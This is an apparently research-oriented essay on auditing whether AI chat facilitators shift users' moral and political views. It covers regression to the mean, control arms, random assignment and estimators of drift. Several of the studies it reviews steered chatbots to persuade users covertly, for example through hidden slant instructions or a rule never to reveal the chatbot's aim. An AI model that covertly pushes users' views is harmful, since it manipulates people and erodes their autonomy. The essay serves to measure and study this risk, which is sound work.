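A rating reflects both a person's usual view and passing influences, such as their mood or how they happened to read the question. Among people who give an unusually high rating, these influences will have pushed more ratings up than down. The group's average will therefore tend to fall the next time, even if nobody's usual view has changed, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The abstract of *Regression to the mean* (2005) notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows, and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first measurement.

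If r is the retest reliability and the overall average is stable, a selected group's expected average the second time is:

overall average + r × (group's first average − overall average)

The experiment by Teng and colleagues shows how easily this can complicate a result. They asked 53 people to rate eight scenarios from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), talk with a chatbot for five minutes after each rating, and then rate the scenario again. In four of the chats, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. The other four chats were about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

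Among the 26 participants with results in both directions, ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.49 to 7.10, and ratings it tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44. Ratings of the control scenarios averaged 5.40 both times. This doesn't rule out regression to the mean, because the control average combines high and low ratings, whose movements toward the middle would cancel out.

Suppose the retest reliability is 0.8 and the overall average is 5.40. Regression alone would then produce:

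- a fall of 0.2 × (7.49 − 5.40) = 0.42, compared with an observed fall of 0.39
- a rise of 0.2 × (5.40 − 3.19) = 0.44, compared with an observed rise of 1.25

The fall could therefore be entirely regression, while the rise is nearly three times as large as regression would explain. The assumed reliability of 0.8 matters more for the fall, which is larger than regression would explain only if reliability is above about 0.81. For the rise, that threshold is about 0.43. Reliability over five minutes may well be higher than the 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found over a week, because people can remember their first answer.

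Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group changed significantly between the first two ratings. The ratings that the chatbot tried to change moved significantly more than those of the matching controls, both downward (p = 0.045) and upward (p = 0.008), though the downward difference was only just significant. This is better evidence than the overall control average, and it suggests that regression was weak over five minutes.

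The paper's main summary measure does not have this protection. It counts a change in a targeted scenario as positive if the rating moved the way the chatbot was pushing, but counts a change in a control scenario as positive only if the rating rose. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the score for targeted scenarios but largely cancel out among the controls. The researchers could have fixed this by scoring each control scenario as if the chatbot had tried to change the user's rating there too.

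Two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had lowered averaged 6.97, and those it had raised averaged 4.67. The researchers conclude that the effects lasted and strengthened. But ratings of the control scenarios that participants had first rated above 5 also fell significantly after the second rating, which the researchers attribute to regression. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not change significantly over the same period, so the difference between them and comparable control ratings shrank. The researchers do not report how far each group's ratings fell from first to last, which would show how much of the difference remained.

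The rise had reached 1.48 points after two weeks, about twice what regression to the mean would produce even with a reliability of 0.66. The experiment's evidence that a chatbot can make moral judgments stricter is therefore much stronger than its evidence that a chatbot can make them more lenient, though the evidence on strictness comes from only 26 people.

A second measurement before the chats would have helped. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends using one early measurement to sort people into groups and another as the baseline, preferably taken on different occasions. Suppose the service's auditor wants to know how A affects users who rate the family statement below 30. If ratings are normally distributed with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a reliability of 0.8, the results might look like this:

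| Users who first rate the statement below 30 | First rating | Second rating, before the session | Rating after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 19.5 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Facilitator A, true effect of 3 points | 19.5 | 25.6 | 28.6 |

A's users seem to rise by 9.1 points when measured from the first rating, but they rise by 3 when measured from the second. If users give both early ratings on the same afternoon, the same mood may affect both, and some of the regression will not appear until later. This may be why the high control ratings in Teng and colleagues' experiment held steady for five minutes but fell over two weeks.

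The control arm also corrects for regression to the mean here. Its users rise by 6.1 points from the first rating, and subtracting this from 9.1 leaves 3. When the auditor compares everyone assigned to A with everyone in the control arm, regression affects both groups equally, apart from chance differences in their starting ratings. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, which concerns clinical trials for pain, suggests grouping people by their starting scores before randomizing, so that high and low scores are balanced across the arms. Without a control arm, regression can inflate any estimate of how much of the gap between users' ratings and a model's default is closed by a session.

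### What a control arm removes and what it leaves

Asking people the same question twice can affect their second answer. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which can hide a change in their views. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between rounds to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. Being asked a question can also prompt people to think about it, and this can change their answers without any advice.

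Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, asked some participants to think of reasons for their answers to 48 dilemmas and others to go with their gut reactions. Across three experiments, those who thought of reasons were 0.36 to 0.54 standard deviations more sensitive to moral norms. The usual measure, how often people accept harm for a better outcome, showed no significant difference in any experiment. In the third experiment, asking people to think about their intuitions did not have the same effect, so the effect seems to come from looking for reasons rather than from thinking in general.

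Guided reflection asks users for reasons, so the control users should also write down reasons for their ratings. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake the effect of reflection for the effect of the facilitator. The control chats in Teng and colleagues' experiment were about unrelated topics, so the comparison includes any effect of thinking about the scenario for five minutes. To check whether giving a first rating affects the final one, the service can have a random portion of each arm skip the first rating. Random assignment makes the arms similar at the start, so the auditor can still compare these users' final ratings across arms.

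Outside events can push ratings either way. News of a famine might make many people more concerned about strangers. If it broke between the two measurements, anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the change to the facilitator. A control arm removes this error as long as all arms run on the same dates. Giving everyone A in March and B in April would not work.

A control arm does not remove floor and ceiling effects, because users who already answer 100 cannot go higher. If a fifth of A's users start there, a facilitator that would otherwise raise everyone's rating by 5 points can raise the measured average by at most 4. Noise can only lower these users' ratings, which can look like moderation. The auditor should choose contrast items that most users initially rate near the middle of the scale, and pilot them with the service's own users. Teng and colleagues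 chose scenarios that had averaged between 4.57 and 4.90 in a pilot, but 21 participants in the experiment rated none of their four targeted scenarios below 5, so the chatbot had little chance to make their judgments stricter.

*Demand effects*, in which people give the answer they think the researcher or the model wants, are a more serious threat. Users will usually guess that answer from the position the facilitator seemed to favour, so the error is in the same direction as drift. Comparing A with B does not remove this error, because each group may be trying to please a different facilitator.

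Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot never to reveal which way it was pushing. The experimenter did not understand Chinese, the language of the chats, so participants could speak without worrying about being judged. Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But people can notice that a chatbot is pushing them without finding it convincing, and the researchers do not report asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

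The service can reduce demand effects by sending the later ratings as a separate survey that does not mention the session and mixes the contrast items with other questions. It can also estimate how strong these effects might be by telling some users who have not talked to a facilitator which answer the researchers expect. If these users' ratings move by 1 point and those of A's users move by 5, a wish to please is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

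A session can also change what a statement or a point on the scale means to users. After half an hour discussing famine, a user may take "strangers' needs" to mean food and medicine, and so agree more strongly that they count as much as the family's needs, even if their view of less urgent needs hasn't changed. This error can go in either direction, and the control arm does not remove it because it depends on what the facilitator chose to discuss. Concrete questions, such as how a parent should divide £1,000 between piano lessons and a famine appeal, leave less room for reinterpretation. The auditor can also include a few extreme cases that nearly everyone should rate the same way before and after. If those ratings move, users are probably using the scale differently.

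Finally, some users will not return for the later ratings. If 100 of A's 1,000 users start at 30 and drop out, the average starting rating of those who remain rises from 50 to 52.2 without anyone changing their mind. Comparing each remaining user's later rating with their own earlier one avoids this error, but the result is still biased if the users who drop out changed by a different amount from those who stay. Suppose A moves half its users by 6 points and the rest not at all, for an average of 3. If a third of the unmoved users drop out, the average among those who remain is 3.6.

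Six of Teng and colleagues' 53 participants did not return after two weeks. They did not differ significantly from the others in age, gender or first ratings, but with only six people, even a large difference could have gone undetected. Even if the two groups started out alike, the chatbot may have affected them differently. Online studies often lose a larger share of participants. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recruited 461 people, 356 of whom returned a week later, and analyzed data from 288 after attention checks.

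The auditor should try equally hard to reach missing users in every arm and report how many each arm lost. Recalculating the result with the missing users counted as having not changed position is also worthwhile. In the example, this brings the estimate back from 3.6 to 3.

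## Randomly assigning users to facilitators with different values

Ratings before and after a session show how far users' views moved, but not why. If users of the fictional service could choose between A and B, people who were already coming to think that strangers count as much as family might prefer A. A's users would then move toward 80 even if A had no influence. Random assignment prevents this because the groups then differ at the start only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

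It also makes some causes of change cancel out. The average change in each arm can be written as a sum of four parts:

- t is the change that would have happened anyway, for instance because of news or regression to the mean
- r is the effect of thinking about the statements
- g is the effect of discussing them with any facilitator, whatever its values
- a and b are the effects of A's and B's own leanings

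| Arm | Average change | Example (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator A | t + r + g + a | 5 |
| Facilitator B | t + r + g + b | −1 |
| Reflection alone | t + r | 2 |
| Talk with a chatbot about something unrelated | t | 0 |

Subtracting one arm from another removes the effects they share. A minus B gives a − b, which is 6 points in the example. A minus reflection alone gives g + a, or 3 points, which is the drift toward A's default defined earlier. Reflection alone minus unrelated talk gives r, or 2 points. Real effects may not simply add, since news of a famine might matter more to people who have just discussed one. But the sums are still useful for seeing which effects each comparison can separate and which it mixes together. For example, if half an hour with any facilitator raises the rating by 1 point, only 2 of the 3 points are due to A's leanings.

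### What random assignment leaves in place

Demand effects remain, because A's and B's users may each try to please their own facilitator. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much this matters. In its experiment, 299 Democrats and Republicans talked with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" produced the slant. One task was to discuss two obscure political topics, and the other was to divide a city's spare funds among four services. Participants generally moved toward their version's slant, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Democrats with the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

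*Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that about half of the people given a slanted version of the chatbot recognized the slant when asked afterwards, and that it influenced them just as much as it influenced the others. If people had mainly been trying to please the chatbot, those who recognized the slant should have changed their opinions more. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers did not randomly assign who noticed the slant, and wary people may be both quicker to spot it and harder to persuade.

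Random assignment also ensures comparable groups only if the analysis includes everyone who was assigned. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots but analyzed only those who had at least six interactions. If people who dislike their chatbot's values tend to leave early, a rule like this removes the most resistant people, possibly more from one arm than from another.

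The *intention-to-treat effect* avoids this problem. It is the average difference between everyone assigned to one arm and everyone assigned to another, whether or not they discussed the topic. Suppose 250 of A's 1,000 users never open their session and the other 750 move 4 points further than they would have in the control arm. The intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. This understates the effect of having a session, but it correctly measures the effect of offering A to all 1,000 users. The service still needs final ratings from the 250 who never opened their session.

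Session length causes a similar difficulty. If users find A more engaging than B, A's users will talk for longer, and some of the difference between the arms will come from the extra time. Giving both facilitators the same session limit is better than comparing only users who sent, say, ten messages. If ten messages is typical for A but unusually many for B, B's ten-message users will be exceptionally interested in the subject, and the two groups will no longer be similar. But if the service's real sessions have no limit, the extra time is part of A's influence and belongs in the estimate.

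### Two facilitators steered in opposite directions

Researchers can test whether users follow a facilitator's values at all by steering two copies of one model in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues did this with two versions of GPT-4o, one arguing from deontological principles, which rule out some acts however much good they would do, and the other from utilitarian principles, which favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. They measured participants' moral views with process dissociation, which gives each person separate scores for rejecting harm (D) and concern for outcomes (U).

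In Study 1, participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbot versions, and participants discussed each dilemma with it before judging that dilemma again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. The 124 people in the final sample had 6,106 exchanges with the chatbots, or two to three per person per dilemma. The table shows their average scores in standardized units.

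| | Before | During the session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, deontological version | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| D, utilitarian version | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| U, deontological version | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| U, utilitarian version | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The groups started out almost level. After the conversations they differed by d = 0.90 on D and d = 0.98 on U, each in the direction of their chatbot's principles. If ratings of a statement had a standard deviation of 20 points, a d of 0.90 would be a difference of 18 points. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The difference in D had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

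The design helps explain why these effects are so large. The researchers gave each version of the chatbot a consistent moral theory, whereas an ordinary facilitator's leanings are usually weaker and less uniform. Participants also discussed the same dilemmas used to measure the effect, and judged each one right after hearing the chatbot's view. Lyu and colleagues interpret the effect's persistence as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. But the third round used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. A few unfamiliar dilemmas in that round would have shown whether people had adopted a principle or only changed particular verdicts.

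Dropout is a smaller worry. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 did not complete all three rounds, and the researchers excluded two more. Anyone who left before the second round had not yet been assigned to a chatbot, so they cannot have made the arms differ. Even if all 36 were lost after assignment, and the missing members of the two arms did not differ, the two-week differences would still be about 0.41 and 0.57.

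Study 2 added a control arm whose members judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The final sample was 274 people in the United States, and the chatbot conversations included 9,879 exchanges. Nobody judged the dilemmas beforehand, so the comparison is between the arms' final scores.

| Arm | D | U |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological version | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| No chatbot | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Utilitarian version | −0.28 | 0.62 |

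Comparing each chatbot arm with the control arm shows how much each version contributed to the gap between them, which an experiment without a control arm could not show. The two chatbot arms differ by 0.73 on D, mostly because the deontological version raised D by 0.63 (d = 0.77). The utilitarian version hardly changed it. On U, the arms differ by 1.21, and the two versions contributed about equally. One lowered U by 0.60 (d = −0.75) and the other raised it by 0.61 (d = 0.67).

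The control participants did not have to discuss or defend their answers, so part of the rise in D could come from looking for reasons. Ng and colleagues found that this can make people more sensitive to moral norms. The utilitarian arm provides a partial check, since its members also discussed every dilemma and their D scores did not rise. Either the discussion itself had little effect on D or the utilitarian arguments cancelled out that effect.

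The researchers also removed four people who gave only utilitarian answers, because such answers make the formula for D divide by zero. These people were probably most common in the utilitarian arm, so removing them probably made that version look slightly less influential than it was. An auditor who uses process dissociation should decide in advance how to score these users instead of dropping them.

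#### The effect on policy views

After the dilemmas, participants in Study 2 rated 11 new policies that a local government might introduce, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, firearm restrictions and compulsory military service. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it, both from 1 to 7. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies.

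Lyu and colleagues analyzed the ratings using *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an influence passes through an intermediate step. The *indirect effect* is the chatbot's effect on the D score multiplied by the difference in policy ratings between people whose D scores differ by one unit. The deontological version had a significant negative indirect effect through D on agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and on voting intentions for all 11. The effects on agreement ranged from −0.20 for the death penalty, the only one that was not significant, to −0.52 for abortion freedom. The utilitarian version had no significant indirect effects through U.

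This is much weaker evidence than the effect on the dilemmas, because random assignment supports only the first of the two numbers, and the second is a correlation. The deontological version raised D by 0.63, so an indirect effect of −0.52 implies that people with a D score one unit higher agreed about 0.8 points less with abortion freedom. Religious people might have higher D scores and also oppose abortion for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. The indirect effect could then be negative even if the conversations changed no one's view of abortion. Comparing average policy ratings between the deontological and control arms would be a safer test, since it does not depend on this correlation. Lyu and colleagues had also mistakenly preregistered a different form of mediation analysis that did not suit their data.

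The 11 policies are also alike in that opposing any of them means giving a low rating. In the dilemmas, too, people reject harm by answering that an action is not appropriate. If the deontological version made people more likely to reject proposals in general, ratings would fall for both gun control and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues similarly suggest that people avoided endorsing changes that might do wrong. Rewording half the policies as proposals to keep the current law would have helped distinguish moral objections from a general tendency to say no.

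### Leanings that every arm shares

Comparing unmodified commercial models, which are what people use, shows an auditor how the products differ but misses any leaning they share. Suppose the service replaced B with C, another commercial model whose default on the family statement is also 80. If A and C each pull their users up by 3 points, the difference between them is zero, and the auditor might report that neither causes drift.

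This is a realistic possibility. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left when the asker gave no sign of a view. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that six commercial models changed users' policy views in much the same way, so comparing those models only with each other would have revealed little.

Models that argue for the same position can also differ in how strongly they move people. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) randomly assigned 19,145 people across two experiments to models instructed to persuade or to a placebo such as an unrelated video. In the first experiment, all four models argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Compared with the placebo, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support by 22.4 percentage points and Grok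 4 by 18.8. Across the two issues in that experiment, an instruction to rely on information reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 but slightly increased the effects of the other three models.

So if A's users end up 2 points above C's, the auditor cannot conclude that A and C have different values, because A may just be more persuasive. Adding an arm in which users reflect without a facilitator helps with both problems. If two models share a default, their users should move in the same direction relative to that arm, though perhaps by different amounts. The two groups should move in opposite directions if the models' defaults lie on opposite sides of users' starting views, as A's and B's do on the family statement.

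#### Why a neutral facilitator is a poor baseline

Another option is to run the same model with and without an instruction to be neutral. This keeps the model's knowledge and fluency the same and tests a remedy that the service could adopt. But it measures only what the instruction changes. If A moves its users by 3 points without the instruction and by 2 points with it, the comparison detects only 1 of the 3 points of drift.

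Fisher and colleagues' experiment shows the danger of using a neutral chatbot as the baseline. Their neutral version looked neutral on the Political Compass Test, declining to take a stance on 76% of it. Yet on the two topics that liberals usually support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law called the Lacey Act, people from both parties moved in a liberal direction after talking with it. The liberal version's users ended up in about the same place as the neutral version's, so the liberal version seemed to have no influence on these topics. The conservative version seemed to have a very strong influence. A control group that used no chatbot would have shown how far the neutral version moved people.

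Its users may have come to like the policies once they understood them, rather than by following a hidden leaning. These topics were obscure, and 80.7% of participants' opening questions asked what the topic was. In the notation above, a shift caused by better understanding would be part of g, the effect of discussing the matter with any informed partner. To separate g from a shared leaning, the auditor needs an arm that provides similar information and questions without a language model.

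Balanced conversations can also change minds without pushing people either way. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 participants, 31% of those who talked with a balanced chatbot changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is unknown how many of the 31% would have changed their opinion anyway.

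### What models do when nobody tells them to persuade

The steered experiments show that facilitators can shift people's views. An audit usually has to find out whether a facilitator does this under its ordinary instructions, and two other experiments come closer to testing that.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism has "not gone far enough" (0) or has "gone too far" (10). Three groups then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, lasting about ten minutes on average. In two of these groups, the model was assigned one of the two positions and instructed to maintain its stance "if tenable". In the third, it was given the topic but no position. The model was not instructed to persuade in any group. A fourth group recorded a short statement of their views without talking to a model. Everyone then rated the question again.

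| Arm | People | Average change | Difference from reflection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds "not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.91 |
| Model has no assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Reflection alone | 164 | −0.22 | – |
| Model holds "too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.40 |

People who talked with the model that had no assigned position moved toward "not far enough". The main estimate, which adjusts for people's first ratings, is b = −0.37 (p = 0.011) for someone who started at the middle of the scale. People in the reflection-only arm moved in the same direction, so relying only on the 0.54 shift between ratings before and after the conversation would have overstated the model's influence by about two-thirds.

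The table also shows that comparing two steered arms only with each other can miss a leaning they share. The 1.31-point difference between those arms doesn't measure the model's default leaning. But their average difference from reflection alone is about −0.25, close to the −0.32 for the model without a position. The results are consistent with steering moving people about 0.65 points in either direction, on top of a shift of about 0.25 points toward "not far enough" across all the conversations.

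Which steered version looks more influential depends on the baseline. The "not far enough" version moved people more than twice as far as the "too far" version when both were compared with reflection alone, but slightly less far (0.59 against 0.72) when both were compared with the model that had no position.

Frantzi and colleagues attribute the shared push to GPT-4o's own leanings. This is plausible, given the evidence that such models lean left, but the experiment does not establish it. Participants who reflected alone made only a brief recording, while the others talked for ten minutes. Participants might have moved the same way after ten minutes with a friend, or they might have found it awkward to criticize feminism in a conversation. The researchers also infer the model's leaning partly from the shift in opinions, but they would need to measure it separately to show that people moved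 toward it.

The two steered versions also differed in how they handled disagreement. When users disagreed with it, the "not far enough" version engaged with their stated reasons in 82.7% of conversations. The "too far" version did so in only 24.5%, and it changed the subject and hedged more often. An auditor who steers a model in two directions should check the transcripts for this kind of difference, because the version that engages less may not show how persuasive its position could be.

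Dropout may have affected the results somewhat. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 are missing from the analysis. The difference in losses between the arms was not significant, but it was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.064). Many people left because of technical problems with the voice system, which the reflection-only arm did not use. The experiment also covered only one topic and one model, since retired, and measured opinions only right after the conversation.

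In the other experiment, participants read text instead of having a conversation. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote a default version, a liberal version and a conservative version. All were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

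Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a small but significant difference (d = 0.14). The liberal summaries moved readers further in the same direction (d = 0.28), and the conservative ones moved them the other way (d = −0.13). The default summaries had no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, so the overall result is not especially robust. The comparison also measures GPT-4o's slant relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. If Wikipedia's entries on these events lean conservative, even a balanced summary would leave readers more liberal than Wikipedia would.

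The two experiments nevertheless found effects of roughly the same size. In the voice study, the model without a position moved people by about 0.12 standard deviations compared with reflection alone, while users of the two steered versions ended up about 0.49 apart. For the historical summaries, the figures are 0.14 and about 0.41. In both, the model's ordinary behaviour had a quarter to a third of the effect of steering it in opposite directions. On a statement with a standard deviation of 20 points, the ordinary model would shift answers by 2 to 3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.13 takes nearly 50 times as many users as detecting the 0.90 that Lyu and colleagues found, so an auditor who expected differences that large would recruit far too few.

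### A set of arms for the example service

The service already has the three most important arms, which are A, B and reflection alone. Comparing A with B best tests whether the facilitators' different values matter, because both groups have the same kind of guided session. Comparing each with reflection alone shows which facilitator is responsible for any difference between A and B, and whether both move users in the same direction. The following arms would add to these comparisons.

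| Additional arm | What its users do | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Answer a written list of questions, half of them chosen by people on each side of the issue | How much of the change any structured questioning would produce |
| A steered both ways | Have a session with a version of A that argues for one side or the other | Whether the ratings can detect influence at all |
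| A with a neutrality instruction | Have a session with A, which also has instructions to favour neither side | Whether the instruction reduces drift |
| Unrelated talk | Discuss travel, for example, with A | What reflection does by itself |

The arm with fixed questions deserves priority because A and B may share leanings on the four statements where their defaults are about the same. Suppose that on one of these statements, A's and B's users both rise by 5 points, users with the fixed questions rise by 3, and those who reflect alone rise by 2. Of the 3-point difference between using a facilitator and reflecting alone, 1 point is probably the effect of structured questioning and 2 may come from a shared leaning. The fixed list is an imperfect substitute for a facilitator because it cannot respond to what users write, but it gives the auditor a better estimate than assuming that g is zero.

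The steered arms matter most if the audit finds no difference between the ratings of A's and B's users. The facilitators may then be harmless, or the ratings may be too crude to detect their effects. If strongly steered versions of A do move the same ratings, crude ratings become a less likely explanation. These arms can be small, because about 63 users in each would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time. Users in these arms should have volunteered for an experiment, and the service should tell them afterwards what the instructions were, as Frantzi and colleagues did.

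The auditor can add the arm with unrelated conversation later. Reflection affects users in every other arm, so its effect cancels out when the auditor compares those arms to measure drift. The unrelated-conversation arm becomes useful if the auditor suspects that merely chatting with an AI changes users' answers, for example because some of the statements are about AI.

The service should assign users rather than sessions, so that nobody talks with both A and B. It should give both facilitators the same name, greeting and time limit, run all the arms on the same dates, and keep the model versions unchanged until the last rating comes in. Every user, including those who left after one message, then receives the same final survey, and the auditor counts each user in the arm the service first assigned them to.

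## Testing whether revisions move toward the model's defaults

The auditor can test whether users moved toward their facilitator's positions by using the recorded defaults, the ratings from before and after each session, and the random assignment to arms. But some of the obvious tests would show drift even among people who had never talked with a facilitator.

### Counting revisions toward the default

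The simplest test compares the share of revisions that go toward A's default with 50%. Suppose users change about half their ratings, as people did in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study. With 1,000 users per arm and six contrast items, each arm produces 3,000 revisions. Among A's users, 57% of the revisions go toward A's default, compared with 53% in the control arm and 50% among B's users.

The standard error of each share is about 1.1 percentage points, including a design effect of 1.4 to allow for several revisions coming from the same user. The control arm's 53% is nearly three standard errors above 50%, even though those users never talked with A. A's 57% is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears, although it is more than six standard errors above 50%.

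News or the act of reflecting could have moved the control users. Noise can also raise the share if the auditor counts every revision toward the default, because regression to the mean tends to carry noisy ratings toward any default near the average. If ratings are normally distributed with a retest reliability of 0.8, and the default is the average rating, about 60% of revisions will go toward it without any influence. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by fixing one direction per statement. Every rise on the family statement then counts as movement toward A, even for a user who starts above 80.

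Only the differences between arms measure influence. With 3,000 revisions per arm, the standard error of a difference is √(2 × 0.25 × 1.4 / 3,000), or about 1.5 points. A's share is 7 points above B's, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 10. A's share is also 4 points above the control arm's. B's is 3 points below the control arm's, a difference that is barely significant.

Even these differences can mislead, because facilitators may affect who revises. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people were nearly twice as likely to change their opinion with a chatbot that always disagreed as with a balanced one. Many of those who changed their opinion with the disagreeing chatbot would probably have kept it with the balanced one. Comparing only the people who revised would therefore mean comparing different kinds of people. The table shows how this could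 go wrong for one statement, with 1,000 users in each arm.

| | Control arm | Facilitator A |
|---|---|---|
| Users who move toward A's default | 180 | 345 |
| Users who move away from it | 120 | 255 |
| Users who keep their rating | 700 | 400 |
| Share of revisions toward A's default | 60% | 57.5% |
| Average movement, if every revision is 10 points | 0.6 | 0.9 |

A's users moved further toward its default on average, but someone looking only at the share of revisions would conclude that A pushes people away from it. The share also counts a 1-point revision the same as a 30-point one. The main measure should therefore be the average movement toward A's default among everyone in the arm, counting unchanged ratings as zero.

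### Regressing change on distance from the default

If A pulls users toward its default, those who start further away should move more. An auditor might therefore regress each user's change on their starting distance from the default and take the slope as λ, the *share of the gap closed*. This is the fraction of that distance that a session removes on average.

The slope will be positive even if nobody's view changes. Let Y be a user's usual view, which stays the same, and let E₁ and E₂ be independent errors in the two ratings, with equal variance. If the default is d, then:

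- change = (Y + E₂) − (Y + E₁) = E₂ − E₁
- distance = d − Y − E₁

The error in the first rating, E₁, enters both quantities with a minus sign, so they rise and fall together. Their covariance is Var(E), and the variance of the distance is Var(Y) + Var(E). Dividing one by the other gives the slope:

slope = Var(E) / (Var(Y) + Var(E)) = 1 − reliability

With the reliability of 0.66 that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found, the slope is 0.34, so the auditor would report that a session closes about a third of the gap when it closes none of it. The result would also look very solid, with a correlation of 0.41 between distance and change. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives the formula for this correlation between a first measurement and the change that follows.

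The slope also does not depend on the default. The default is the same for every user who rates a given statement, so changing it shifts all the distances equally and affects only the intercept. The slope is 0.34 whether the auditor uses A's default of 80, B's default of 20 or an impossible default of 1,000, so it cannot show which position users moved toward.

The same algebra appears in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, which concerns a dispute about whether stroke patients regain a fixed proportion of their lost function. The slope of recovery on the distance to the maximum score and the slope of the final score on the first score always add up to 1, and the maximum score affects neither slope.

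Medical researchers have run into this problem with real treatments. In *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) describe trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients whose pressure was highest at the start saw it drop the most. The drugs seemed more effective for these patients, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

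One remedy, Blomqvist's method, subtracts the part of the slope that comes from noise. If k is the share of the variance in first ratings that is error, or 1 minus the reliability, then:

corrected λ = (slope − k) / (1 − k)

Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated weight data for 500 children. It was accurate when they gave it the right error variance and biased otherwise. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale*, an analysis of asthma drugs, provides a test with real patients. In four studies, 45 people took two exercise tests, both after a placebo. Regressing the change in their results on their first result gave a slope of −0.153 even without treatment, and the correction brought it to −0.049. The slope for the drugs was −0.691, and the correction hardly changed it (−0.653).

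An auditor looking for a λ of about 0.05 has much less room for error in the assumed reliability. If the true reliability is 0.66 and the auditor assumes 0.70, the corrected estimate of λ will be 0.06 even when the true λ is zero.

Dividing each user's change by their initial distance from the default does not help either. Psychologists who study advice call this ratio the *weight of advice*. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that the ratio can be unstable when the advice is close to a person's first answer. If the default is 80, a user who goes from 78 to 84 has a weight of 3, while one who goes from 20 to 23 has a weight of 0.05. An average over users would depend mostly on those who started near the default.

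Regression to the mean also biases the ratio. With an average rating of 50 and a reliability of 0.66, the rating of a user who first answers 20 will rise by about 10 points without any influence, which is 17% of the way to A's default. The rating of a user who first answers 70 will fall by about 7 points, which gives a weight of −0.68.

### Estimating λ from the difference between arms

Random assignment gives users with the same starting views different defaults to move toward. Suppose each user's second rating follows this rule:

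second rating = first rating + λ × (default − first rating) + other changes

The first ratings and the other changes are the same on average in both arms, so they cancel in the comparison:

A's average change − B's average change = λ × (A's default − B's default)

When the defaults on a statement are 40 points apart, a difference of 2 points gives λ = 2/40 = 0.05. On the family statement, A's users move up 5 points and B's users move down 1, a difference of 6 points. The defaults there are 60 points apart, so λ = 6/60 = 0.10.

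In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated this quantity for pension choices. They asked 400 employed South Koreans to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, showed each of them one of two AI recommendations at random, and let them revise. The aggressive recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the conservative one. People who saw it ended up with 13.7 points more in those products, which gives a λ of 0.34. Across all 11 products, the estimate was 0.37, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.43. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference.

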